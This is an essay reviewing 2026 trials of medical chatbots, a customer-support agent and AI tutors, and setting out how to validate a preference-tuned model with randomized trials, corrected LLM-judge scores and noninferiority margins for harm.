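*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions behind the choice.

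When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users' answers contained one, the control group's rate would be about 47%.

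For patients, choosing the right response matters more than naming the condition. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not a large benefit.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at choosing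 among the suggestions.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got the advice to lie down in a dark room.

Tuning a medical model to name a relevant condition in 98% of cases instead of 95% would therefore address a problem that few of these users had. Tuning it to ask about missing symptoms or to give one clear recommendation might help more. But a test that gives the model the complete scenario can't detect either improvement.

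Two cheaper tests failed to predict the users' difficulties. The researchers collected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario. They also replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. Their results also varied much less, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right response either in all ten attempts or in none.

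The simulation also didn't show which scenarios would be hard for people. For naming conditions, the relationship between simulated and real scores was about zero with all three models. Ten scenarios per model allow only a rough estimate, but even at the upper end of the likely range for GPT-4o, people would score only about three points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored ten points higher.

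The models in this trial date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would also do better. A model that asks good questions might well avoid many of the failures, but only another trial with people could confirm this. The trial of chatbots for preparing doctor's visits used a somewhat newer model, but it measured ratings, not decisions.

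The participants were also acting. Someone with a real headache knows details that no written scenario contains, and has more reason to read the answer carefully than a participant earning £2.25. But real patients may be too frightened to describe their symptoms well. The percentages for real patients may therefore be quite a bit higher or lower.

### A customer service system in daily use

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles customer chats at T-Tech. A 7-billion-parameter model reads the chat and the operator's screen and proposes the next step, such as opening a form or sending a message. The researchers trained it with SFT on records of human operators' actions. Operators then accepted or corrected its proposals, and the researchers used these decisions to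 train a second model, the critic, to estimate whether an operator would accept a given step. The system carries out important steps on its own if the critic's score is high enough, and otherwise hands over to a person.

For a week, the company randomly assigned about 15,500 customers to human operators alone and about 15,500 to the automated system. Operators spent 139.15 seconds per customer with the system and 227.37 seconds without it, a reduction of 39% (95% confidence interval 35 to 42%). This is strong evidence that the system saves operators' time.

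The system also completed 45% of sessions without an operator. This figure is harder to interpret because it includes sessions in which the customer didn't reply before a time limit, which could mean that she had what she needed or that she gave up in frustration.

Another test measured the effect of letting the system finish sessions without an operator's confirmation. Time per customer fell from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds, which the paper reports as a 25% decrease. The drop of 37.53 seconds is 20% of the original time and 25% of the new time, so the researchers probably divided by the new time by mistake. Their confidence interval of 23 to 28% doesn't include 20%, so it probably contains the same error.

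### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal quality

Saving operators' time is good for customers only if the company still solves their problems, so trained staff scored samples of chats from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had handled them. They deducted points for faults such as false information, a wrong transfer or an impolite tone, and their scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.8. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in quality and concluded that the system saves time "without degrading support quality".

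That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a harmful one. Suppose the staff score 400 chats from each group, and scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the value the researchers assumed when they planned their samples. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 4.2 points either side of the observed difference. If the automated chats score three points lower on average, the interval runs from −7.2 to +1.2, so the difference isn't significant, but the true loss could be seven points.

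A week of scoring at that rate would give 2,800 chats per group and narrow the margin to about 1.6 points. An average loss of 1.5 points could still go undetected, and a loss of that size could mean that one chat in 50 fell from a perfect 100 to 25.

To show that quality is about equal, researchers first have to decide how large a loss they would accept. They can then check whether the confidence interval excludes a larger loss. The paper's results table gives an interval for each time saving but none for quality, so readers can't check this.

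The quality scores also come from the company's staff, who use the same form to evaluate employees. The company monitors customer satisfaction as a warning signal, but the published comparisons cover only operators' time and the staff's scores, so they don't show whether customers waited less or were happier with the result.

### Operators' corrections as preference pairs

Each time an experienced T-Tech operator corrected the model, the researchers gained a preference pair: the rejected step and the operator's better one. DPO on these pairs lowered the model's accuracy on recorded cases from 76.03% to 69.97%, and a related method lowered it to 68.73%, although the pairs looked ideal for preference tuning. The company therefore deployed a system without it.

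The researchers examined why operators had rejected 9,370 suggestions over four days. They sorted the rejections into seven groups, had people review 100 from each, and estimated the overall shares from these samples. The model had made a mistake in about 43.2% of cases. In another 37.2%, its suggestion was acceptable, but the operator preferred softer wording, added an emoji or carried out an optional check first. DPO treats both kinds of rejection the same, so it trains the model to avoid acceptable messages as well as wrong ones.

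Borovkov and colleagues offer two further explanations. The pairs came only from cases where an operator had stepped in, so they overrepresented difficult situations. Many pairs also followed the same pattern, with the operator clicking a button where the model would have sent a message. The model could therefore lower its loss by clicking buttons more often, without learning when a click was appropriate.

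Like other reference scores, this accuracy figure measures only agreement with what the operator did, so the drop doesn't prove that the DPO model would have served customers worse. The drop was still a good reason not to try that model on thousands of customers.

Operators' decisions were more useful for training the critic. Operators had accepted 74.7% of the steps it approved, compared with 70.8% when the researchers relied on the first model's own confidence. Noisy labels that failed to improve the model's choices could still help the system decide when to ask a person.

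### Clients' results and lawyers' time

Law firms can easily measure how long a lawyer takes to draft a letter with a model's help. But a client benefits only if the firm charges less, finishes sooner or gets a better result, and may gain nothing if the lawyer spends the saved time on another case.

A tool that helps the professional can hurt the recipient. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomized trial in which some teachers received an AI assistant. Such tools can produce lesson plans and class materials in seconds, but these teachers' students felt less motivated to learn. Students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial also scored lower on standardized final exams. A trial that recorded only how quickly teachers prepared their lessons would have missed both effects.

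Legal research can also stop too early. Schneiders and colleagues measured how willing people were to act on ChatGPT-4o's advice, and Hu and colleagues counted correct citations, but neither study followed a case to its end. For the homeowner with the metal fence, the relevant outcome would be whether she tore down a fence she was legally allowed to keep.

For tenants facing eviction, researchers could record whether they responded to the court in time, whether they kept their home and how much they owed afterwards. Court files contain some of this information. But a tenant who negotiates two more months before moving out may have achieved what she wanted, even though the file shows that she lost the apartment. Researchers would therefore need to ask tenants about their goals at the start.

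Such a trial takes longer than a test of drafting speed, because cases can last for months and many end in private settlements. Researchers could get an earlier result by checking whether clients filed the right form before the deadline. This measure is closer to the client's interests than the lawyer's speed is, although a form filed on time can still contain a losing argument.

### Three AI tutors with different results

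Outcomes are easier to measure in education, because schools test their students anyway. Three trials from 2026 show how much the results can vary.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 math classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their math lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, had students work with Gemini in pairs and then led a class discussion. An outside company wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

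*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a two-year study of students who were behind in math at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Some grades used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial sessions. The others kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

In the third trial, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) compared students at the University of Maryland who had an AI tutor built into their course with students who didn't. The trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors.

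All three trials report effects in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts each effect into the new percentile rank of a student who would otherwise have been at the 50th percentile.

| Trial | Effect in standard deviations | New percentile of a middle student |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | 52nd to 53rd |
| Maryland, sections of the same course | −0.37 | 36th |

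The estimate for Sierra Leone is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were stronger at the start also gained more. By the report's estimate, the effect was about 0.45 for students who started one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for those who started one standard deviation below it. A tutor can therefore help the average student but do little for those who most need help.

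In Tennessee, the median student messaged the tutor on only a third of the days she practiced, and in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low also note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so practice alone could explain them.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organization's founder, emphasizes a larger effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimate for students who took part actively for a full year. Asking about regular use is reasonable, but this estimate still combines the effects of practice and the tutor. Another experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), found some evidence that AI help adds to the benefit of ordinary practice software. The gains on a later test were only marginally significant,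 and they appeared when the help was part of a routine that required students to master each exercise.

The Maryland result is less certain than the table suggests. Across all courses, the estimated effect was −0.29, significant only at the 10% level. The effect was also measured in final grades, and instructors can grade differently, a problem that a common exam would avoid. But students with the tutor were 0.90 standard deviations less active on the university's learning website. They may have used the tutor in place of activities that would have taught them more.

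The trials differ in the students' ages, the subjects, the tests and the models, so comparing them can't establish why the results differ. A plausible reason is how each course used its tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around it. In Tennessee, students had to ask for help, and most didn't. In Maryland, the tutor may have displaced other work. If these differences in use explain the results, the same model could help students in one school and harm them in another, and "aligned with students" would describe a model together with its setting.

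### Learning compared with ratings

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students learned more. But the students' course evaluations, which the researchers used to measure satisfaction, didn't change, so a university that relied on them would have concluded that the tools made no difference.

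Experts' ratings can also be poor predictors of how much students learn. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested students on half of the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Experienced tutors separately compared lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI models. Some models that did badly in these comparisons still raised students' scores about as much as human tutors did.

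This study also shows how to support a claim that two methods work equally well. The researchers treated the two kinds of tutoring as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 4.09 percentage points of zero. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, and the interval ran from −2.18 to +1.03, so the overall result met this standard, but the result for the verbal half of the exam alone did not.

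Students who used the AI tutors did about 6 percentage points better than those who watched unrelated videos. No group practiced GRE questions without a tutor, so some of that gain might have come from the practice rather than the conversation. The post-test came right after the tutoring, so it doesn't show how much students remembered a month later.

### LearnLM in British classrooms

LearnLM is the tutor in these trials most like the models in papers on preference tuning. Google made it by fine-tuning its general model Gemini 2.0 Flash for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, tested it with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools.

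The researchers randomly assigned students to receive either written hints or chat tutoring when they got a math question wrong. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM with a human supervisor. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

The most informative outcome was whether the student answered the first question on the next topic correctly. Students did so 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out that LearnLM was slightly worse.

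Supervisors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged. When they edited a message, the most common reason (44.3% of edits) was to adjust the pace so that students didn't lose patience. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. Its questions may have helped students learn, and the supervisors may have kept students from leaving because of them. The trial can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show how students would have done with LearnLM alone.

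The LearnLM trial also can't show what the fine-tuning contributed, because no group worked with the original Gemini 2.0 Flash under the same conditions. LearnLM received detailed instructions to teach by asking questions and an explanation of the student's likely misconception. The original model might have done just as well with the same instructions, explanation and supervisors.

### What a trial can credit to preference tuning

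Let $T$ be the average result with a tuned model, $U$ the result with the same model before tuning, and $N$ the result with the usual service. A trial that compares the tuned model with the usual service measures the left side of this equation:

$$T - N = (U - N) + (T - U)$$

Only $T - U$, the difference between results with the tuned and untuned models, is the effect of tuning. Suppose 66% of students solve a new problem after working with a tuned tutor and 58% do after their usual lessons, a gain of 8 percentage points. If 65% would have solved it after working with the untuned model, tuning added one point. If 70% would have, tuning lowered the share by four points, and the school should have used the untuned model.

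To measure $T - U$, researchers have to randomize recipients between the tuned model and its untuned predecessor. None of the trials above did this:

| Trial | Recipients had | Comparison group had | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | One of three chatbots | Their usual sources | Access to a chatbot |
| Borovkov and colleagues | SFT model with a critic | Human operators | The whole automated system |
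| *Teaching with Gemini* | Lessons built around Gemini | Usual lessons | New lesson format and Gemini together |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Usual remedial lessons | Practice and tutor together |
| Liu and colleagues | Course with an AI tutor | Course without one | Access to the tutor |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | LearnLM with a supervisor | Human tutor alone | Model, instructions and supervision together |

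A trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey came close to the right design. According to Tech & Learning, the researchers made two tutors, both from GPT-4. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and gave away answers, while the other had instructions to help students find the answers themselves. A third group had no AI tutor. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students with the first tutor solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without help, a harm the second tutor avoided.

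Both tutors ran on GPT-4, so the difference between them must come from their instructions. The same trial would measure the effect of preference tuning if the two groups used versions of a model that had identical instructions and differed only in preference tuning.

A trial of preference tuning should compare the tuned model with the version from just before that step, usually the SFT model. If researchers compare the DPO model with the base model instead, they measure the combined effect of SFT and DPO, and SFT often accounts for most of the change. Both versions also need the same search tools, safety filters and human checks. Close supervision can hide a real difference, because a tutor who rewrites every poor message makes the two versions look more alike to students.

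Even this comparison doesn't show why the tuning worked. The model may have improved simply from training on more good answers. Researchers can test this with a third version that continues SFT on the preferred answers alone. To credit the improvement to its own doctors' judgment, a hospital also needs a version trained in the same way on someone else's choices, such as those of nurses or patients.

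## How to design a credible validation

Suppose an online electronics retailer uses a language model to answer complaints by email. The company trained the model with SFT on good replies from its archive, then with DPO on the choices of a model judge. The judge compared pairs of the SFT model's replies using a rubric that gives points for an apology, a clear next step and a polite ending. The company now wants to announce that the new model serves customers better.

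### Writing down the claim

The company should begin with one sentence that names the recipient, the comparison and the outcome, such as "Customers who complain by email are more likely to have their complaint resolved within 30 days if the DPO model answers than if the SFT model does."

This claim determines what evidence the company needs. It is about what happens to customers, so a judge's win rate or a satisfaction score can't establish it. It also attributes the difference to the choice of model, so the company has to assign customers to the two models at random. To show that customers prefer the new replies, the company would need only their choices, and to show that the replies contain fewer errors, it would need only people who can recognize the errors.

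The test must also define "resolved". Counting everyone who stops writing would include customers who gave up, which is a problem with T-Tech's figure for sessions completed without an operator. Here, a complaint counts as resolved if the customer receives what the company owes her within 30 days, or a correct explanation if it owes her nothing. Staff check this in the company's records without knowing which model answered.

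The trial with customers should come last, since a bad model could cost them money. Before that, specialists can check whether the replies are correct, and customers can say whether the replies are clear.

### What to compare the model with

The main comparison is with the SFT model under the same conditions, which isolates the effect of DPO.

The company should also test a current general model with carefully written instructions, to find out whether tuning was necessary. In the study of how counselors respond to resistance, a written instruction improved rapport more than DPO did, without a clear loss of persistence. If the company's DPO model beats its predecessor but not the prompted model, the preference data helped, but the company may not need them. For a fair comparison, whoever writes the instructions should have the company's policies and a set of practice complaints for refining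 the instructions, and should finish before seeing the test complaints.

Length can distort both comparisons. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, constructs an example in which new style rules shorten a chatbot's feedback, but the LLM judge favors longer text. The judge's scores for 60 practice sessions show a tie, and the developer could not detect the bias from those scores alone.

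Suppose the retailer's SFT model writes 90 words on average and the DPO model 160. A statistical adjustment for length works only if the two models often write replies of similar length. A simpler approach is to also test the SFT model with an instruction to write about 160 words. If this version does as well as the DPO model, the retailer can get the same improvement by adding one line to its prompt.

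Adjusting for reply length would be a mistake in the trial with customers. If longer replies resolve more complaints because they explain how to return a parcel, customers benefit from the extra words.

### Keeping training and testing apart

To avoid circularity, the main test should not use the judge that labeled the training pairs, that judge's rubric, or any simulated customer used in training. The company should choose a judge from a different developer and have complaint specialists write a new rubric based on company policies and consumer law.

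The test complaints should date from after the company collected its training data and come from customers who don't appear in those data. The new judge's prompt should also be developed on a separate set of examples. Arawjo warns against changing a judge's prompt after looking at the human ratings that will later be used to correct its scores. Even an informal change can fit the judge to those replies, making its errors look smaller than they are on other replies.

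### Experts judge correctness

Complaint specialists rate each reply from 0 to 10 for correctness. A reply that wrongly tells a customer that the guarantee doesn't cover her vacuum cleaner's battery gets a low score, however kind it is. Suppose each rating takes ten minutes because the specialist has to look up the order.

Kim proposes a two-stage design that saves much of this time. The judge rates all $N$ replies, and specialists rate $n$ of them, chosen at random. If $x_i$ is the judge's rating of reply $i$, $y_i$ is the specialist's, and $H$ is the set of replies that specialists rated, the estimated average is

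$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in H} (y_i - x_i)$$

The second term corrects the judge's average for its average error. Suppose the judge gives 2,000 replies an average score of 7.9. On the 65 replies that specialists also rated, the judge averaged 8.0 and the specialists 7.4, so the judge scored them 0.6 points too high on average. The corrected estimate is 7.9 − 0.6 = 7.3.

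Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimator. It is valid if either the predictions of the missing human ratings or the assumed probability that a reply gets a human rating is correct. The company knows this probability because it randomly picks which replies humans rate, so the estimate is valid even with a poor judge, though less precise.

To plan the number of ratings, let $n^*$ be how many human ratings would give the desired precision without a judge. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict, which is the square of their correlation. Kim's variance formula then implies

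$$n = \frac{n^*(1 - R^2)}{1 - R^2 n^*/N}$$

If $R^2$ is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 replies, 65 human ratings are enough to match the precision of 200, since 200 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.07) ≈ 64.5. Even if the judge rates more replies, at least 60 human ratings are needed, because the judge can't predict the remaining 30% of the variation.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 65 human ratings alone would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.49 points. Adding the judge's scores reduces the margin to about 0.28, as long as the company first rescales them to predict the specialists' ratings as closely as possible. Each version of the model needs its own estimate, so the specialists rate 130 replies for the main comparison, ideally one from each version to each of the same 65 complaints. The margin for the difference between the versions is about 0.39 points if the errors in the two estimates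 are independent. Detecting smaller differences would require more ratings.

An $R^2$ of 0.7 is a demanding assumption, because it requires a correlation of 0.84. In the comparison of a model judge with people experienced in math tutoring, the correlation for overall quality was 0.71, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.5. The table shows how many human ratings the company needs for the precision of 200:

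| $R^2$ | With 2,000 judged replies | Minimum for any number of judged replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 164 | 160 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 |

If the company plans for an $R^2$ of 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, its 65 ratings are worth only about 126. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value, since a small pilot study can overestimate $R^2$. Based on his simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for an $R^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using the judge if it is below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each version.

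The pilot should match the planned analysis. If the company analyzes the difference between the two replies to each complaint, it needs the $R^2$ for that difference. A judge may recognize that replies to complicated complaints are usually worse without being able to tell which of two replies to the same complaint is better.

A scale from 0 to 10 is also safer than a label of "correct" or "incorrect". Suppose a tenth of replies are incorrect, and the judge also marks a tenth as incorrect. With an $R^2$ of 0.7, the judge and the specialists would disagree on about two replies in a sample of 65. In about one such sample in seven, they would disagree on none, so the correction would be zero and the judge would appear perfect.

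Kim also calculates how to divide the human ratings when the judge is more reliable on some items than on others. Suppose the judge's $R^2$ is 0.8 for 500 complaints about late parcels and 0.3 for 500 about guarantees. To match the precision of 200 ratings, specialists should rate 33 replies about parcels and 61 about guarantees, 94 in total. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101, only slightly more. The formula above assumes equal sampling, so if the rates differ, the company has to weight each correction by the inverse of that reply's chance of being selected.

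### Why high agreement isn't enough

The correction can be needed even when the judge agrees closely with the specialists. Arawjo simulated studies with a biased judge and no real difference to find. In one case with a kappa of 0.81, tests on the judge's uncorrected scores found a significant difference about 37% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. On graded scales, the risk of a false positive was often highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. A plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias can become statistically significant.

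*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human labels as essential for correcting an LLM judge's bias. It finds that human ratings alone can be more precise than the judge's corrected scores, depending on how often the judge recognizes good and bad answers and how common good answers are.

Kim's method treats the specialists' ratings as the truth, so it can't correct their mistakes, and it doesn't deal with experts who contradict each other. It is also designed for single replies, so the company would need other methods to evaluate a long exchange with a customer.

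### Customers judge clarity and fit

The company can ask people who recently complained to compare the two models' replies to their own complaint, shown in random order and without labels. About 200 of these comparisons are enough to detect a true win rate of 60%, if each customer judges one pair and few call it a tie. Specialists should first remove replies with errors, so that nobody acts on them. The company should report how many replies the specialists removed from each model, because the comparison leaves those out.

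Customers may like a reply they have misunderstood, so before showing the second reply, the company can ask what the customer has to do next and by when. Suppose nine in ten customers know from the SFT model's reply that they have 14 days to return a faulty speaker, but only seven in ten know it from the DPO model's. The deadline is then harder to find in the DPO model's replies, even if customers think those replies are friendlier.

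The company can also ask whether the offer suits the customer. A student whose laptop fails three days before an exam might rather borrow one immediately than get a full refund in ten days.

### Publishing disagreement

Two specialists should independently rate each reply in the human sample, and the company should publish both sets of ratings. If the specialists disagree about whether a guarantee covers a cracked screen, one of them may have made a mistake, or the policy may be unclear. Readers can't investigate either possibility if they see only an average.

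Tam and colleagues recommend a different procedure in QUEST, their framework for human evaluation in healthcare. If raters disagree, the researchers revise the guidelines, retrain the raters and repeat the evaluation until agreement is high enough, for example a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. This is a good way to train raters on practice material. But if researchers use it on the test replies, the final kappa no longer measures how closely independent specialists would agree. They should publish the original ratings and report any later consensus separately.

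Experts and customers will also disagree. If a reply correctly refuses a refund for a phone that fell into a lake, the experts may give it 10 points and the customer 0. An average of 5 would make the reply look mediocre, so the company should report the two ratings separately.

### The trial with customers

If these tests reveal no serious problem, the company can start the trial. It should randomize customers rather than messages, so that each customer always gets the same model. It should also analyze all customers in the groups they were assigned to, even if an employee took over the conversation. If it excluded those cases, a model that handed over more of its difficult complaints would look better than it is.

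To detect a change in the share of resolved complaints from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Suppose the SFT model resolves 70% of complaints, and the company would consider a rise to 73% worthwhile. It then needs about 3,550 customers per group, or 7,100 in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

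| Share of complaints resolved | Customers per group |
|---|---|
| From 70% to 71% | 32,600 |
| From 70% to 73% | 3,550 |
| From 70% to 75% | 1,250 |
| From 70% to 80% | 290 |

A third group for the prompted model would require another 3,550 customers. The company may prefer to add this group only if the prompted model did well in the earlier tests.

### A margin for harm

A model that resolves more complaints could still harm other customers. Suppose 4% of customers lose money because of the SFT model's replies, for instance by paying for a repair that the guarantee covered. Before the trial, the company should set a margin, the largest increase in this share that it would accept, such as 1.5 percentage points. The DPO model passes only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the increase is below this margin. Statisticians call this a noninferiority test because only a change for the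 worse matters.

With 3,550 customers per group, the DPO model has about a 90% chance of passing if the two models are equally harmful. If the trial finds 4.3% with DPO and 4.0% with SFT, the interval runs from about −0.6 to +1.2 percentage points, and the DPO model passes. If it finds 4.7% with DPO and still 4.0% with SFT, the interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.6 points, and the DPO model fails even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

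A margin of 1.5 points would allow up to 15 more customers in every 1,000 to lose money, in exchange for 30 more resolved complaints. This may be acceptable if they lose a \$5 delivery fee, but probably not if they lose the price of a laptop. The company should ask customers or a consumer organization to help choose the margin, because statistics can't determine whether the trade-off is acceptable.

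### Counting rare harms separately

Some replies are too dangerous to be judged by an average or a percentage margin. Suppose a customer writes that her electric scooter's battery gets hot, and the model tells her to leave it charging overnight. If this reply gets 0 points instead of 8, the average for 2,000 replies falls by only 0.004 points.

If one reply in 500 is dangerous, a random sample of 65 has only a 12% chance of including one. Specialists should therefore also read every reply that the judge flags as dangerous, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many dangerous replies the judge misses. The company can also write 300 test complaints about heat, smoke and electric shocks. It should report these results separately from the average, because such complaints are far rarer in its inbox than in this test.

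If the company checks $n$ replies and finds none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as about $3/n$, the upper limit at 95% confidence. With 300 hazard complaints, the limit is 1%. With 3,550 ordinary complaints, it is about one in 1,200. At that rate, a company that receives 500,000 complaints a year could still send more than 400 dangerous replies annually.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

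Before the trial starts, the company should publish a protocol with the claim, the definition of "resolved", the number of customers, the end date and the margin for harm. Otherwise it could choose its analysis after seeing the data, for example by counting complaints resolved within 14 days instead of 30, including only refunds, or leaving out customers who wrote at Christmas. If the two models are equally good and the company tries 20 independent analyses, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level.

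The end date matters for the same reason. If the company checks the results every morning and stops on the first day they are significant, it will find false improvements much more than 5% of the time. It can still report unplanned analyses if it labels them as such. An unexpected drop in resolved complaints among customers who write in Spanish, for example, would be worth investigating.

Studies of language models can follow the same rules as other trials. For instance, *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* (2025) is part of a prospective study listed in the German clinical trial registry.

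### Patients, clients and students

A trial of a model that drafts replies to patients could measure whether patients take the right next step, such as coming to the clinic the same day for a swollen leg. A clinician should approve every reply during the trial, and the researchers should save the original drafts so they can also compare the models without the clinician's corrections.

Patients can also help design the study. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a German rheumatology study, two patient partners worked on the chatbot's instructions, the study design, the questionnaire and the analysis. They made the instructions more empathetic, clarified the questions and simplified the disclaimer. A patient organization had nominated them and they were unpaid, so they may not be typical patients, but they could still notice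 confusing questions before hundreds of people had to answer them.

For a legal advice model, lawyers from outside the project should check whether the advice states the law correctly, and the outcome could be whether clients file the right form on time. Most legal aid offices have far fewer clients than a retailer has customers. With 400 clients per group, an office could reliably detect a rise from 70% to 79% in the share who file the right form on time, but not a rise from 70% to 73%. To detect smaller rises, several offices could run the trial together and randomize clients within each office.

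To validate an AI tutor, teachers should check its mathematics, and students can show whether they understand a hint by attempting the next step. The outcome should be a test on new problems, which students take a week later without the tutor. If possible, the researchers should randomize students within each class, because randomizing whole classes would require many more students. They could also set a separate margin for harm among students who start out behind, since these students gained the least from the lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone.

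### What current reporting standards ask

Healthcare researchers already have several standards for studies of language models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) cover preference tuning in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. They ask researchers to report the tuning method, its goals, the characteristics of the people who evaluated the result, and the number of people who labeled the data. The papers on MedGo and MentalHospital don't give that last number.

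TRIPOD-LLM's items on patient involvement, study protocols and registration apply only if researchers evaluate the model in a healthcare setting as part of clinical work. So a team that tunes a model on doctors' choices and tests it on stored questions doesn't have to report, under the guideline, that no patients took part.

Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, present a checklist called CHART. Researchers who follow it report how they chose the sample size, whether evaluators knew which chatbot they were rating, and whether any responses were harmful. They also give details of "any" patient involvement in writing the prompts or evaluating the answers, so they can comply without involving patients. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* follows CHART and has "patient-facing safety" as its main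 outcome, although no patients took part. It does state that its results aren't evidence of patient outcomes.

CHART also includes a study protocol among the items to report, but *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, one completed checklist, marks this item "N/A". CHART doesn't cover randomized trials, and Huo and colleagues refer researchers to other guidelines for those.

QUEST advises researchers to consider both the users of a model and the people it affects, and to choose evaluators who resemble the actual users. It lists patients among the people affected, but in its example of a model that helps emergency staff decide which patients to treat first, only physicians and nurses rate the output, including its empathy.

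QUEST recommends at least 130 samples for clinical decision support and for answering patients' questions, and 100 for other uses. Tam and colleagues took these figures from the upper range of earlier studies, not from a calculation of the precision researchers need. If 90% of 130 answers are correct, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which may be small enough to reject a bad model but is too large to detect a small improvement from DPO.

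None of the three standards specifically recommends comparing the tuned model with the model before preference tuning. TRIPOD-LLM and CHART are reporting guidelines, so a paper can follow them fully and still provide weak evidence. Researchers also might not use them. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found only one that cited a reporting guideline for language models.

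### What a small team can claim

A doctoral student with one graphics card can't run a trial with 7,100 customers, and might object that a standard like this leaves research on professional models to large companies. But the full design is necessary only for the full claim. A cheaper study is sound if its authors claim only what they tested:

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new questions with checked answers | The tuned model answers these questions correctly more often |
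| 65 expert ratings and 2,000 judge ratings per version | Specialists would rate the tuned model's replies as more accurate |
| 200 customers, each comparing two replies to their own complaint | Customers prefer the tuned model's replies |
| A randomized trial with 7,100 customers | The tuned model resolves more complaints |

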